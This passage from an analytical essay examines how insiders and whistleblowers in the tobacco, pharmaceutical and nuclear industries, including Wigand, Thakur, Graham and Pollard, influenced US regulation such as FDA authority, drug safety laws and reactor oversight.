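Wigand began secretly helping the FDA, travelling under an assumed name. Kessler's policy was to trust only informants whose accounts he could corroborate, and Wigand supplied leads that the agency could check. He suggested searching for patents on high-nicotine tobacco, and a librarian found one in Brazil, written in Portuguese, for a plant called Y-1. Its leaves were about 6% nicotine by weight, well above any standard commercial variety. In May 1994 company representatives had told the FDA that Brown & Williamson had not bred tobacco to control nicotine. In June, when officials confronted them with evidence that the company had grown Y-1 in Brazil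 and shipped it to the United States, they admitted that it had. Brown & Williamson held at least 3.5 million pounds of Y-1 (about 1,600 tonnes) and had used it in about five American brands.

Wigand also told the agency that manufacturers used ammonia to convert nicotine into a "free" form, which the body may absorb faster. The FDA later obtained a 1991 company handbook that described the technique and linked free nicotine to greater "impact" and "satisfaction". William Farone, a former director of applied research at Philip Morris, also helped the agency by explaining how the company used stronger tobacco to maintain nicotine levels in low-tar cigarettes. Some informants were so frightened that Kessler knew them only by code names.

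In 1995 Wigand gave an interview to the CBS programme 60 Minutes, but the network did not broadcast it at first. The programme later admitted that CBS managers had feared a multi-billion-dollar lawsuit for interfering with his confidentiality agreement, according to a transcript on McSpotlight, a campaign website. On 21 November Brown & Williamson sued Wigand for theft, fraud and breach of contract, and CBS promised to cover his liability over the interview. That month he also gave a deposition (sworn pre-trial testimony) in Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry. Early in 1996 the Wall Street Journal obtained and published the confidential transcript of his deposition, and CBS broadcast the interview about a week later.

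The company also attacked his character. According to Chamberlain's *Blowing the whistle on the tobacco industry*, it hired private detectives, lawyers and public relations firms and circulated a 500-page dossier on him. The Wall Street Journal investigated the allegations and found "scant evidence" for them. Legal Newsline questioned his financial ties to the lawyers who sue tobacco companies in *Insider Wigand compensated generously as unpaid tobacco fact witness*. Such ties could reasonably make a jury more cautious about his later testimony, but they are irrelevant to Y-1, because the patent exists and the company admitted what it had done.

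### The FDA's rule and its defeat

The FDA proposed a rule in August 1995 and made it final a year later. The rule prohibited sales to anyone under 18, required shops to check the identification of customers under 27 and confined vending machines to adult-only places. It limited most advertisements to black text on a white background. It also barred tobacco companies from advertising outdoors within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds, giving away branded clothing or sponsoring events in a brand's name.

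None of these measures limited nicotine, although nicotine was the main subject of the insiders' evidence. That evidence concerned whether the FDA had any authority over cigarettes. The rule's content came largely from other sources, such as R.J. Reynolds planning papers on how to win young customers and data showing that most smokers start as children. Gilhooley (2002) points out in *Tobacco Unregulated* that Kessler cared more about establishing authority than about any particular rule, because he expected the first rule to be modest.

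The industry sued. A district court upheld the limits on sales but not those on advertising, and an appeals court then struck down the whole rule by two votes to one. On 21 March 2000 the Supreme Court decided that the FDA had no jurisdiction over tobacco products (Tobacco Control Laws, *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson*, 2000). The vote was 5–4 (O'Connor Institute).

Better evidence from insiders would not have saved the FDA's rule. The government's brief, *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (Seth Waxman, Ogden and colleagues, 1999), shows that when the companies asked for judgment without a trial, they accepted for the sake of argument that they intended nicotine's effects, and disputed only what Congress had authorised the FDA to do. The appeals court had even used the danger of cigarettes against the agency, reasoning that if they were as unsafe as the FDA had found,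 the drug laws would require a ban, and that Congress had never wanted one.

### The settlements and the racketeering judgment

Meanwhile the industry was fighting in other courts. States sued to recover the cost of treating smokers under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Former smokers brought a class action in New Orleans, and the Justice Department investigated whether the seven executives had lied to Congress, according to a 1996 Senate speech on the government website GovInfo. A paper for Philip Morris's board dated 30 March 1994, quoted in SourceWatch's *Privileged and Confidential Presentation to the Board*, had already warned that hostile publicity might influence jurors, and called this the most serious concern.

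On 20 June 1997 the industry and the attorneys general of 40 states agreed on a draft settlement worth $368 billion. Brown & Williamson dropped its lawsuit against Wigand as a condition of the deal, but the rest depended on Congress, which never passed the legislation it needed. In November 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 states instead. They agreed to make annual payments, to give up billboards and branded merchandise, and to open many of their internal files to the public. The companies thus accepted by contract some of the FDA restrictions they were still fighting in court, though the contract bound only those that signed it.

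The PBS series Frontline describes Wigand's deposition as the most important evidence to come from inside the industry, while Kessler gives more weight to the documents. Both judgements may be right, since they concern different audiences. FDA officials could study memos for months, but state lawyers preparing for trial needed someone who could explain the memos to a jury, and Frontline credits Wigand with doing that.

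The federal government filed its own suit in 1999, and DeNoble, Wigand and David Kessler all testified. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that Philip Morris and other companies had violated the racketeering law by deceiving the public about smoking. SourceWatch's *The U.S. Government's racketeering case against Big Tobacco* records that she found the companies had concealed scientific research and destroyed documents. DeNoble's account of his laboratory is directly relevant to the finding about concealed research. An appeals court unanimously upheld her ruling in May 2009.

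### The 2009 Act

In June 2009 Congress gave the FDA the authority that the Supreme Court had denied it. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act put the 1996 limits on marketing to young people into effect. It also required graphic warnings on packets and allowed the agency to set standards for tobacco products, including lower nicotine levels. But the FDA may not require zero nicotine or ban all cigarettes.

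Philip Morris supported the Act, which made some campaigners suspicious. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) argues that the Act protected the company in several ways. Products on sale by February 2007 did not need the FDA's approval, but many later ones did, which favoured the market leader. Congress left menthol out of the ban on flavourings, prevented states from setting their own product standards and gave the industry three non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee. Companies could also try to improve their image by saying that the FDA regulated them. The paper cites a precedent from 1965, when Congress required warning labels but blocked states and cities from restricting cigarette advertising. The labels later helped companies defend themselves in court.

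Other evidence suggests that Philip Morris saw some advantage in regulation. In 1999, its staff were preparing for regulation while its lawyers were still fighting the FDA, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the … Institute of Medicine Report* (Tan, Kyriss and Glantz, 2013).

The Act's supporters replied that they could not win any authority over tobacco without a compromise. Glantz and colleagues report this argument and concede that barring the FDA from requiring zero nicotine or banning cigarettes outright does little harm, and that industry representatives sit without votes on other FDA committees. They also note that the main terms dated from several years earlier, when Republicans seemed likely to control the government for a long time. The defence is convincing for that period but weaker for 2009, after an election and a racketeering ruling had strengthened the campaigners'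 position. Philip Morris's support for the Act is little evidence of whether the law was weak, since the critics themselves say that even a perfect law would have benefited the company.

### How much did the insiders cause?

The former employees did not start the FDA's inquiry. The agency had the patents before it spoke to DeNoble, and it opened the formal investigation before Williams's papers surfaced or Wigand stopped honouring his agreement. Wigand could have influenced the proposed rule only through his earlier secret help, because the FDA published it about six months before his television interview was broadcast.

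The insiders added evidence of intent, which the FDA used openly. Its 1996 decision quoted the general counsel's memo from Williams's papers, and Kessler believed that the final rule also discussed the ammonia handbook. But the agency may not have needed this evidence. According to the brief by Waxman and colleagues, the FDA gave three reasons for finding intent: any reasonable manufacturer would foresee that people smoke to satisfy an addiction, most smokers do smoke for that reason, and the companies' own research and statements showed that they had this in mind. The agency held that each reason was sufficient alone, and it could have established the first two without any insider.

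But an agency that expects a lawsuit has a strong reason to claim that each of its arguments is sufficient by itself. In 1993, officials already knew that nicotine was addictive, but they did not think this was enough to act on. Kessler's testimony that the evidence became much stronger in May 1994 is consistent with that caution. He led the investigation and was defending its findings, so he may have overstated how good the evidence was, but he had no obvious motive for ranking a paralegal's copied documents above his own agency's laboratory work. The insiders most likely made the FDA willing to assert an authority that it might have claimed on other grounds.

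Epidemiologists' findings that smoking kills led to warning labels in the United States in 1965. Other federal restrictions followed, including the end of broadcast advertising and, later, smoke-free flights. In Britain, a European directive made health warnings compulsory in 1991, three years before the American disclosures. Governments could therefore regulate cigarettes without whistleblowers, but even strong proof of harm did not establish what manufacturers intended.

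The state lawsuits are the most serious rival explanation. Through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents, lawyers eventually obtained far more than Williams had copied, and the public archive now holds millions of pages. Similar memos would probably have emerged by about 1998 without Williams. But the two causes are hard to separate because Wigand also helped the states. The difference of a few years may also have mattered, because Kessler left the FDA early in 1997 and a successor without the papers might never have attempted a rule.

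The insiders influenced the 2009 Act less directly, because it came after a Supreme Court defeat, a change of strategy at Philip Morris and the 2008 election. Their influence is easiest to trace through the 1996 restrictions that Congress revived, but those restrictions dealt with shops and advertisements, and neither DeNoble's rat experiments nor the Y-1 patent had provided evidence about either.

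## How did pharmaceutical insiders change the regulation of medicines?

The FDA had to fight for authority over cigarettes, but it had already regulated medicines for decades. Since 1938 manufacturers have had to show that a new drug is safe before selling it, and since 1962 they have also had to show that it works. Disasters prompted both requirements. In 1937 an untested antibiotic killed scores of American children, and by 1962 thalidomide, a sleeping pill, had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness* (2007). Insiders who came forward later mostly showed that companies were breaking existing rules.

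The FDA needed insiders because it judges a medicine largely on the manufacturer's own data. Gary Buehler, who ran the agency's generic drugs office for ten years, said the approval system "requires the ethical behavior of the applicant" (Eban, 2013). *Dirty medicine*, Eban's investigation for Fortune magazine, describes what happened when one applicant lied.

Government health programmes also buy many drugs. If a company breaks the law to sell them a drug, it may have caused a false claim on public money, and an employee can bring a qui tam suit for a share of what the government recovers. An employee worried about patients could therefore alert the authorities by filing such a suit.

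### David Franklin and Neurontin

In December 1993 the FDA approved Neurontin, made by Warner-Lambert's Parke-Davis division, only as an add-on treatment for people with epilepsy already taking another drug. Doctors may prescribe a medicine for unapproved, or "off-label," uses, but its manufacturer may not promote those uses. David Franklin had been a medical liaison at the company, where liaisons promoted off-label uses to doctors and presented themselves, often falsely, as scientific experts. In 1996, as CBS News reported, he filed a qui tam suit, which started the federal investigation.

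The FDA knew which uses of Neurontin it had approved, and it had rejected the drug as a sole treatment for epilepsy, but it was much less likely to know what sales staff told doctors in private. The Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million to Resolve Criminal & Civil Health Care Liability* (2004) describes the methods that investigators found. Warner-Lambert paid doctors to attend "consultants meetings" that involved little consulting, some of them in Hawaii or at the Atlanta Olympics. It paid others to let a sales representative sit in on patient visits and suggest treatments. When one speaker at a supposedly independent event intended to make unfavourable remarks, the company planted people in the audience to ask helpful questions. It promoted Neurontin for bipolar disorder even though a study had found that a placebo worked as well or better.

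Warner-Lambert could have asked the FDA to approve the new uses of Neurontin, but chose not to because approval might have helped cheap generic copies compete with a successor drug it was developing. Annual Neurontin sales to the Department of Veterans Affairs rose from $287,000 in 1994 to $43.2 million in 2002, though illegal marketing accounted for only part of the increase.

The case ended in May 2004, more than seven years after Franklin sued. Warner-Lambert agreed to plead guilty to two felonies and pay a $240 million criminal fine. It also paid $152 million for losses to Medicaid and $38 million to settle the states' consumer protection claims, for a total of $430 million. Franklin received about $24.6 million. Pfizer, which had bought Warner-Lambert in 2000, accepted a compliance programme to train and supervise its sales staff. According to the California Attorney General (2004),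 $28 million went to educating doctors and consumers about Neurontin. The promotion was already illegal, and the settlement created no new rule.

### Dinesh Thakur and Ranbaxy

Dinesh Thakur, an engineer, joined the Indian generic drug maker Ranbaxy in June 2003. In August 2004 his superior, Rajinder Kumar, learned that World Health Organization (WHO) inspectors had found apparently fabricated tests of Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs at an outside laboratory, with identical results for different patients. Kumar asked Thakur to compare the company's manufacturing data with what it had told regulators around the world.

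Thakur's team found that Ranbaxy had invented data or reused data from other products. Of 163 products approved and sold in Brazil since 2000, the company had fully and accurately tested only eight. In late 2004, Kumar told a board committee that fabricated data affected more than 200 products in over 40 countries. He proposed withdrawing the suspect drugs and informing regulators. The directors did not support him, and he resigned within two days.

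Kumar's resignation left Thakur without a protector. Internal auditors spent ten weeks in his department, and the company then accused him of viewing pornography at work. He said someone had planted the evidence, and he resigned in April 2005. That August he wrote to regulators under a pseudonym, in deliberately broken English, and got no reply. He then wrote to the FDA's commissioner, and an official arranged a conference call.

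The FDA had inspected Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib factory in December 2004 and found nothing wrong. It went back in February 2006 with Thakur's information. Inspectors found that staff routinely discarded raw data, that nobody investigated patients' complaints, and that unidentified samples were in the chambers used to test how drugs age. The WHO's discovery may have made the second team more suspicious, but Thakur also influenced the FDA's instructions. The agency recommended that inspectors collect documents on the day they asked for them, because Thakur had said that staff fabricated papers overnight. Inspectors found the problems even though the FDA had given Ranbaxy almost three months' notice and Thakur had warned that senior managers were at the factories producing documents.

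Enforcement was much slower. Ten days after the conference call, the FDA announced that it had approved a Ranbaxy AIDS drug for children. An official told Thakur that the agency had approved it before he first made contact and could reverse the approval only with proof of fraud. In 2006 the agency stopped considering new applications from Paonta Sahib, but drugs already on sale stayed on the market. In September 2008 it blocked imports of 30 products, 11 of which it had approved after Thakur first made contact. In November 2011 it let Ranbaxy sell the first generic version of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, from an American factory that was not under investigation. The FDA told Eban that it had acted appropriately on the evidence and within its authority. One official had warned Thakur that losing the case on a technicality "would be a crime in itself". That risk was a fair reason to prepare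 carefully, but it doesn't explain why the agency left drugs in pharmacies after barring imports of the same products.

Thakur found a lawyer and filed a qui tam suit in April 2007. A court-approved agreement in January 2012 barred Ranbaxy from making drugs for the US market at two Indian factories until they met manufacturing standards. It also required the company to audit pending applications and withdraw any that contained untrue statements. In May 2013, nearly eight years after Thakur's first email, Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven felonies and agreed to pay $500 million, of which he received about $48.6 million, according to *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (Florence, Luce and colleagues, 2013).

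The guilty plea confirms only part of Thakur's account. Ranbaxy admitted testing drugs weeks or months later than it had reported, and doing tests on the same day when they should have been months apart. It also admitted that outside consultants had identified such problems in 2003 and 2005. The broader claim that data were invented in dozens of countries comes from internal documents and former employees. Ranbaxy declined Eban's requests for interviews, and one former official disputes Thakur's version of a conversation between them.

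### Cheryl Eckard and the Cidra plant

Cheryl Eckard, a quality assurance manager at the British company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), visited its factory in Cidra, Puerto Rico, and later alleged serious and persistent deficiencies there. She said GSK fired her instead of fixing the problems she had warned it about, according to Fierce Pharma's *GSK to pay $750M over adulterated drugs*. She then reported the company to the FDA and brought a qui tam suit in 2004.

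The Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty & Pay $750 Million* describes the defects prosecutors alleged in four drugs made between 2001 and 2005. The factory failed to keep microorganisms out of Kytril, a sterile anti-nausea drug, and Bactroban, a skin ointment. Two-layer tablets of the antidepressant Paxil CR split apart, so patients might have received a piece that had no effect or one that released its dose too quickly. Some tablets of the diabetes drug Avandamet may have contained too much or too little of an active ingredient. Bottles sometimes held different drugs or strengths mixed together.

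A GSK subsidiary agreed to plead guilty in October 2010, more than six years after Eckard went to the authorities. The settlement consisted of $150 million in criminal penalties and $600 million in civil payments. Eckard's share was about $96 million. GSK expressed regret and said it had worked hard to fix the factory before closing it in 2009 because of falling demand.

Eckard's contribution is harder to isolate than Thakur's, because the FDA had already sent GSK a warning letter about its Cidra factory in July 2002, two years before her suit. She could still tell investigators what the company knew and how it had responded to her, which mattered in a case about knowingly false claims.

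| | Franklin | Thakur | Eckard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he or she exposed | Promotion for unapproved uses | Fabricated data and poor manufacturing | Contamination and manufacturing defects |
| Channel | Qui tam suit, 1996 | Emails to regulators, 2005; qui tam suit, 2007 | Report to the FDA and qui tam suit, 2004 |
| From suit to settlement | Over 7 years | 6 years | Over 6 years |
| Company paid | $430 million | $500 million | $750 million |
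| Insider received | $24.6 million | $48.6 million | $96 million |
| Change in practice | Compliance programme | Import ban, audits of data | None that the settlement clearly caused |

All three suits lasted longer than the 4.9-year average in the earlier survey of pharmaceutical whistleblowers. The rewards depended on how much money the US authorities recovered, so they are a poor guide to the danger to patients. Eckard received about twice as much as Thakur, although Thakur's evidence concerned drugs sold in dozens of countries. The prospect of a reward cannot explain Thakur's first report. He told Eban that until he found a lawyer, almost two years later, "I had no idea what a whistleblower was". Beri and Baker note that the leading motives in the survey were integrity, justice and altruism.

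The manufacturing cases changed how the government used existing law. Earlier drug settlements had mostly concerned advertising and promotion. Florence and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, saw the Ranbaxy case as proof that the government would also pursue unsafe manufacturing through the False Claims Act. They thought there were strong legal arguments against this, but the case settled, so the court did not rule on them.

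### David Graham and Vioxx

David Graham, a senior scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, exposed a failure within the agency and kept his job. In November 2004, he told a Senate committee about Vioxx, a painkiller that the US company Merck had withdrawn about seven weeks earlier after a trial showed an increased risk of heart attacks.

Doctors had known for years that Vioxx might raise the risk of heart attacks. In November 2000, Merck's VIGOR trial found five times as many heart attacks among people taking high doses of Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, another painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA changed Vioxx's label about 18 months later but did not put the risk in the "Warnings" section. According to the *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, the change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed high doses.

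Graham and researchers at Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health care provider, spent nearly three years comparing Vioxx with its main competitor, Celebrex. They found that the risk of heart attack or sudden cardiac death was 3.7 times as high with high-dose Vioxx and 1.5 times as high with the low dose. Graham testified that in August 2004 his managers pressed him to soften his conclusions and threatened to stop him from presenting them at a conference. On 22 September a senior manager called the study "a scientific rumor", and eight days later Merck withdrew Vioxx.

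Graham's study implied that the painkiller caused nearly 28,000 additional heart attacks and sudden deaths in the United States. Using the risks seen in Merck's own trials, he estimated 88,000 to 139,000, of which 30–40% were probably fatal. The estimates depend heavily on the choice of comparison drug and on whether trial results hold for ordinary patients.

He blamed the FDA's structure. The office that approved a drug also decided what to do if it later proved dangerous, so acting meant admitting a possible mistake. The Office of Drug Safety could only try to persuade that office. He also objected that the FDA demanded 95% certainty of harm before acting, though studies large enough to provide it were often impossible. He compared this to waiting for a 95% chance of rain before taking an umbrella. But a regulator that acts on weak evidence will sometimes remove a useful drug. In February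 2005 two FDA advisory committees agreed unanimously that Vioxx, Celebrex and a third similar drug, Bextra, increased the risk of heart attack and stroke. A majority still favoured allowing their sale, with strong warnings and limits on advertising, because the benefits outweighed the risks for some patients.

Graham stayed in his job but still faced retaliation. FDA managers made anonymous calls to a whistleblower support group to try to discredit him, according to California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job*, which cites the Washington Post. But he could describe meetings from only weeks before, whereas Thakur had to rely on former colleagues for news from the factories. Graham's main complaint was also unsuited to a qui tam suit, because the government cannot recover money from its own agency for poor judgement.

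### The FDA Amendments Act of 2007

Before 2007 the FDA could require a safety study as a condition of approving a drug, but it could not require a new one once the drug was on sale. If a manufacturer refused to change a label, the agency's main option was to revoke approval or threaten to. That was a drastic step for a medicine that helped some patients, which gave manufacturers bargaining power.

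The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (P.L. 110-85)* (2010) describes the powers that Congress added. The FDA could now:

- require a new study or clinical trial when evidence of a serious risk emerged after approval;
- require a change to a drug's label, under a procedure with time limits;
- require a plan to manage a drug's risks, including restrictions on who could distribute or use it;
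- fine a company that disobeyed, up to $250,000 for one violation and up to $10 million in a single proceeding for continuing ones.

The Act also provided $225 million in industry fees for drug safety over five years and required the FDA to help build a system that searches electronic health databases for unexpected harm. Had the Act been in force after VIGOR, the agency could have ordered Merck to study heart attacks and imposed a stronger warning. But FDA managers thought in 2004 that the existing label was sufficient, so these powers would not have helped unless the managers had changed their minds.

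Part of the path from Vioxx to the Act is documented. In November 2004 the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review the drug safety system, and the institute reported in September 2006. The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety* (2007) compares the bills then before Congress. According to the Department of Health and Human Services, the final Act required an official response to the institute's recommendations. The review had already been proposed when Graham testified, so his testimony did not cause it. He told senators not to expect anything meaningful from it, which turned out to be too pessimistic.

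Graham's testimony caused what the Congressional Research Service called a "furor" and renewed interest in how the FDA works. But Congress passed the Act mainly because the fees funding much of the FDA's work were about to expire. It had to pass a bill by October 2007, and supporters of drug safety could attach their proposals to it. Merck's withdrawal and a controversy over antidepressants for children had already attracted lawmakers' attention. Graham most likely strengthened the case for new powers and directed some of the blame towards the FDA, but a safety section of some kind would probably have passed without him. Congress did not create a separate safety office with its own regulatory powers, the remedy that followed most directly from his complaint.

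Evidence is mixed on whether the Act led the FDA to respond sooner to safety problems. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions Before and After the … Amendments Act*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026) followed 560 new medicines approved between 2001 and 2019 and recorded when the FDA first withdrew a drug over safety, added its most serious type of warning or issued a safety notice. Within five years of approval, the FDA had taken at least one of these steps for 20.7% of the drugs approved before the Act and 14.4% of those approved after it. After adjusting for the kinds of drugs involved, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in the time to first action.

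Among drugs on which the FDA took safety action within five years, the median wait for that action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. This is not clear evidence of improvement, because the comparison omits dangerous drugs that the agency missed or reached later. The share of drugs with a safety action also fell, which could mean either safer approvals or weaker vigilance. Manufacturers have fallen behind on some of the studies the FDA requires of them, with 70% of open studies on schedule in the 2024 fiscal year, according to RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*.

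### The 2012 law on generic drugs

In July 2012 President Barack Obama signed the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act. Generic drug makers agreed to pay about $300 million a year in fees for five years, as Berndt, Conti and Murphy report, and the FDA was to review their applications faster. Foreign factories paid $15,000 to $30,000 more than American ones to cover the FDA's travel costs. By the 2017 fiscal year the FDA had to inspect foreign and domestic plants equally often, according to JD Supra's *Congress Passes FDA User Fee Legislation*.

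This looks like a response to Ranbaxy, a foreign generic manufacturer that had deceived the FDA for years. Thakur's complaint stayed secret until May 2013, ten months after the law, but the public already knew about the 2008 import ban and the January 2012 court agreement. A House committee had also questioned the FDA's handling of the company in 2008. Lawmakers could therefore have had Ranbaxy in mind without knowing about Thakur.

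There were two other strong reasons for the law, a backlog of generic applications and manufacturers' own interests. An industry witness told the Senate HELP Committee, which handles health legislation, that more than 2,700 applications were waiting and that approval took over 30 months on average, five times the legal limit. Manufacturers had an obvious interest in paying for faster reviews, and American ones also wanted foreign competitors to face the same scrutiny.

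The other reason was heparin, a blood thinner. In late 2007 and early 2008 the FDA received hundreds of reports of reactions to contaminated heparin from China, including as many as 81 deaths. A congressman recalled in Vote Smart's *Panel I of a Hearing of the Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee* that the FDA had never inspected the factory that made the active ingredient. Before the 2012 law, the Senate HELP Committee received separate testimony, with heparin as the example, that the FDA had to inspect American plants every two years but had no set schedule for foreign ones. A lawmaker whose own drug safety bill had contained similar provisions also cited the heparin deaths, in Vote Smart's *Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act*.

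The law's provisions suit the problem in the heparin case better than the one at Ranbaxy. More frequent inspections help when nobody has visited a factory, but the FDA had visited Paonta Sahib in December 2004 and approved of what it saw. Thakur's case showed that inspectors needed to arrive unannounced, stay longer and know which records to distrust. The available evidence suggests that Ranbaxy added to a general worry about foreign drugs, but that Thakur's disclosure had little direct effect on the law.

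Foreign inspections became more common around this time. In 2009 the FDA inspected 11% of foreign drug factories and 40% of domestic ones, according to Government Accountability Office figures that Eban cites. By 2013 the agency had increased its foreign visits and stationed staff in India. Some of this progress preceded the law, so the law cannot explain all of it. Equal frequency alone would not have made foreign and domestic inspections alike, because foreign visits could still last less than a week and come with weeks of notice, while domestic ones were unannounced and could take up to six weeks.

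### Were the settlements a cost of business?

Critics of these settlements argue that drug companies treat them as a cost of business. Warner-Lambert's record supports this view. Its Neurontin offences counted as felonies because it already had a conviction under the same drug law. California Healthline's *Pfizer Agrees To Settle Neurontin Whistleblower Lawsuit for $430 Million* reports that the government did not bar Pfizer from public health programmes afterwards. Five years later, Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion over its promotion of other drugs for unapproved uses, including Lyrica, another epilepsy medicine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Officials: Pfizer to pay record $2.3B penalty*.

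Ranbaxy took in $600 million in revenue from generic Lipitor in six months, more than its entire settlement, and prosecutors charged none of its executives. The company made those pills at a different factory from the ones in the criminal case. But the approval of its generic Lipitor shows that a company could still win permission to sell a very valuable product while the government was negotiating over its fraud.

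A company that cares only about money will be deterred when

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from the offence.

Ranbaxy and the government agreed that the company had gained $100 million from its criminal conduct. With a total penalty of $500 million, the conduct would have been profitable on average if the chance of being caught was below 100 ÷ 500 = 20%. Executives whose factory had just passed an inspection could easily have thought the chance was lower. This rough calculation ignores the benefit of paying the penalty years later, and the agreed gain may leave out profits from other products. Insiders can deter such misconduct without any increase in fines, because each additional employee willing to report it raises the chance of being caught.

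There is evidence against the critics too. Ranbaxy's penalty was five times the agreed gain. The company also could no longer sell products from two factories in the US, and it gave up rights to temporary exclusive sales of three pending drugs. Its shares fell 18% after the FDA imposed special controls on its applications in February 2009, and its chief executive left within three months. Pfizer's repeat offence is also weaker evidence than it appears. The largest part of the 2009 case concerned Bextra, which Pfizer withdrew in 2005, so much of the illegal promotion may have happened before the Neurontin settlement could deter the company.

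GSK's lack of FDA warning letters after 2002 is weak evidence that its manufacturing had improved. GSK cited it as a sign of reform in 2010, saying that none of its factories had received a letter since Cidra did in July 2002. But according to prosecutors, Cidra kept making adulterated drugs until 2005, so a factory could evidently have serious defects for three years without receiving another letter.

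## How did nuclear engineers' warnings change reactor regulation?

The US government knew far more about nuclear reactors than the FDA knew about Ranbaxy's factories, because its own engineers reviewed every design before a company could build or run a plant. The engineers who went public in 1976 mostly described problems that officials had already heard of. They disagreed with the officials about how dangerous those problems were and whether reactors should keep running in the meantime.

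### Four resignations

On 13 January 1976 Robert Pollard, an electrical engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), handed in his resignation. The agency's chairman, William Anders, heard about it a few minutes later from Mike Wallace of CBS during an on-camera interview, according to an NRC press release (1976). Pollard had been coordinating the licensing review of Indian Point 3, a reactor north of New York City. He said he could not "in conscience remain silent" about the dangers of nuclear power, as CSIT Newsletter's *News, notes, & comment* (1976) reported.

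The chairman of Consolidated Edison, which had built Indian Point, replied that the plant had run for twelve years without harming the public, according to Time's *Weighing the Evidence*. That record must have come mostly from Unit 1, the oldest reactor on the site, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was refusing to let run until the company improved its safety.

On 2 February Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned from General Electric (GE) in San Jose, California. Hubbard had designed control rooms, and Minor had been responsible for safety and control systems. They had decided in December to resign but waited, and they planned the announcement with James Burch, the president of an antinuclear campaign group. Time's *The San Jose Three* reported that Burch helped them arrange it for maximum effect. All four men belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a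 Californian group devoted to human relationships and reverence for life.

The engineers said they had told their superiors about their doubts, but a GE spokesman denied that they had ever raised broad concerns. A serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had shaken Minor's faith in safety systems he had thought more than adequate. Not all their reasons were technical. Time reported that the three also objected to American plans to sell reactors abroad and to India's test of an atomic bomb. The careful timing gave GE grounds to question their motives, but it had no bearing on whether a reactor's safety systems would work.

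### The weakness in the Mark I

A containment is the leak-tight structure that should hold in steam and radioactive material if a reactor's pipes break. Many plants use a large dry building with room for the steam. GE's boiling water reactors would have needed a bigger, more expensive one, so the company used a system called pressure suppression. Bridenbaugh (1982) described this system in *Prepared Direct Testimony of Dale G. Bridenbaugh*. The reactor sits in a chamber called the dry well. Large vents run from the dry well to a pool in a second chamber, the wet well, and end several feet below the water's surface. If a pipe breaks, steam rushes through the vents and condenses in the pool. Water takes up much less space than steam, so the pressure stays low.

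The Mark I was GE's early standard version of this design. GE based it on tests from 1958 to 1962 and allowed for the overall pressure and heat of an accident, but not for the sudden forces in the first moments. Steam filling the dry well pushes the air there into the pool, throwing the water upwards. The steam that follows can shake the vents and the pool walls as it condenses.

Relief valves, which release steam into the pool when a reactor has to shut down quickly, can cause similar jolts. Around 1971 or 1972, one such release made a small break in the wet well of a German reactor. Others damaged pipe supports at plants in Switzerland, Illinois and Alabama. GE separately identified the forces from a broken pipe between 1972 and 1974, while testing a newer design, the Mark III.

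The government had doubts about pressure suppression even before those tests ended. In September 1972 Hanauer, a senior safety adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, recommended that the agency discourage such containments and eventually stop accepting them in new applications. In *Pressure-Suppression Containments* (1972), he judged that their safety disadvantages outweighed their advantages. His superior, Joseph Hendrie, largely agreed but rejected the idea because it "could well mean the end of nuclear power", according to *Boiling water reactors*, a page published by the antinuclear group NIRS.

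US utilities had built or were building 25 reactors with Mark I containments. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took up the newly discovered forces in February and April 1975. Sixteen utilities asked GE for help, and GE put Bridenbaugh in charge of its response. By July the owners were reporting progress. One of them, an Iowa utility, argued that its plant could safely keep running without modification (Sandford, 1975, *Mark I Containment Program Status Report*).

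Bridenbaugh was thus the manager responsible for studying the problem, and his employer and the regulator knew about it ten months before he resigned. The Committee to Bridge the Gap, an ally of his, says in its *In Memoriam* that he left after failing to persuade GE, the NRC and the utilities to address it.

### Pollard's case against Indian Point

Pollard could report what NRC staff said to one another. *Report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Safety Review Process* (Pollard, 1976) describes the valves that seal pipes passing through a containment. NRC rules generally required these valves to close automatically or stay locked shut, but operators at Indian Point 3 would have to close some by hand. The agency had nevertheless found that the plant met the "intent" of the rules. When Pollard questioned the specialists, their answers indicated that they knew the design did not comply,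 that other licensed plants were no different and that it was too late to require changes.

He also warned that water from an accident could flood the motors of valves needed to control the accident. Consolidated Edison proposed to raise only a few of the motors and rely on new operating procedures for the rest. He objected that Indian Point 2 ran cables for separate safety systems through a single tunnel, where one accident might disable both a system and its backup.

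### Hearings and replies

The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader wrote in *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale* that Senator John Pastore, who had supported nuclear power for two decades, invited all four engineers to testify before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The hearings ran from 18 February to 4 March, and the published record fills 1,797 pages, according to a library entry for the committee's *Investigation of charges relating to nuclear reactor safety* (1976).

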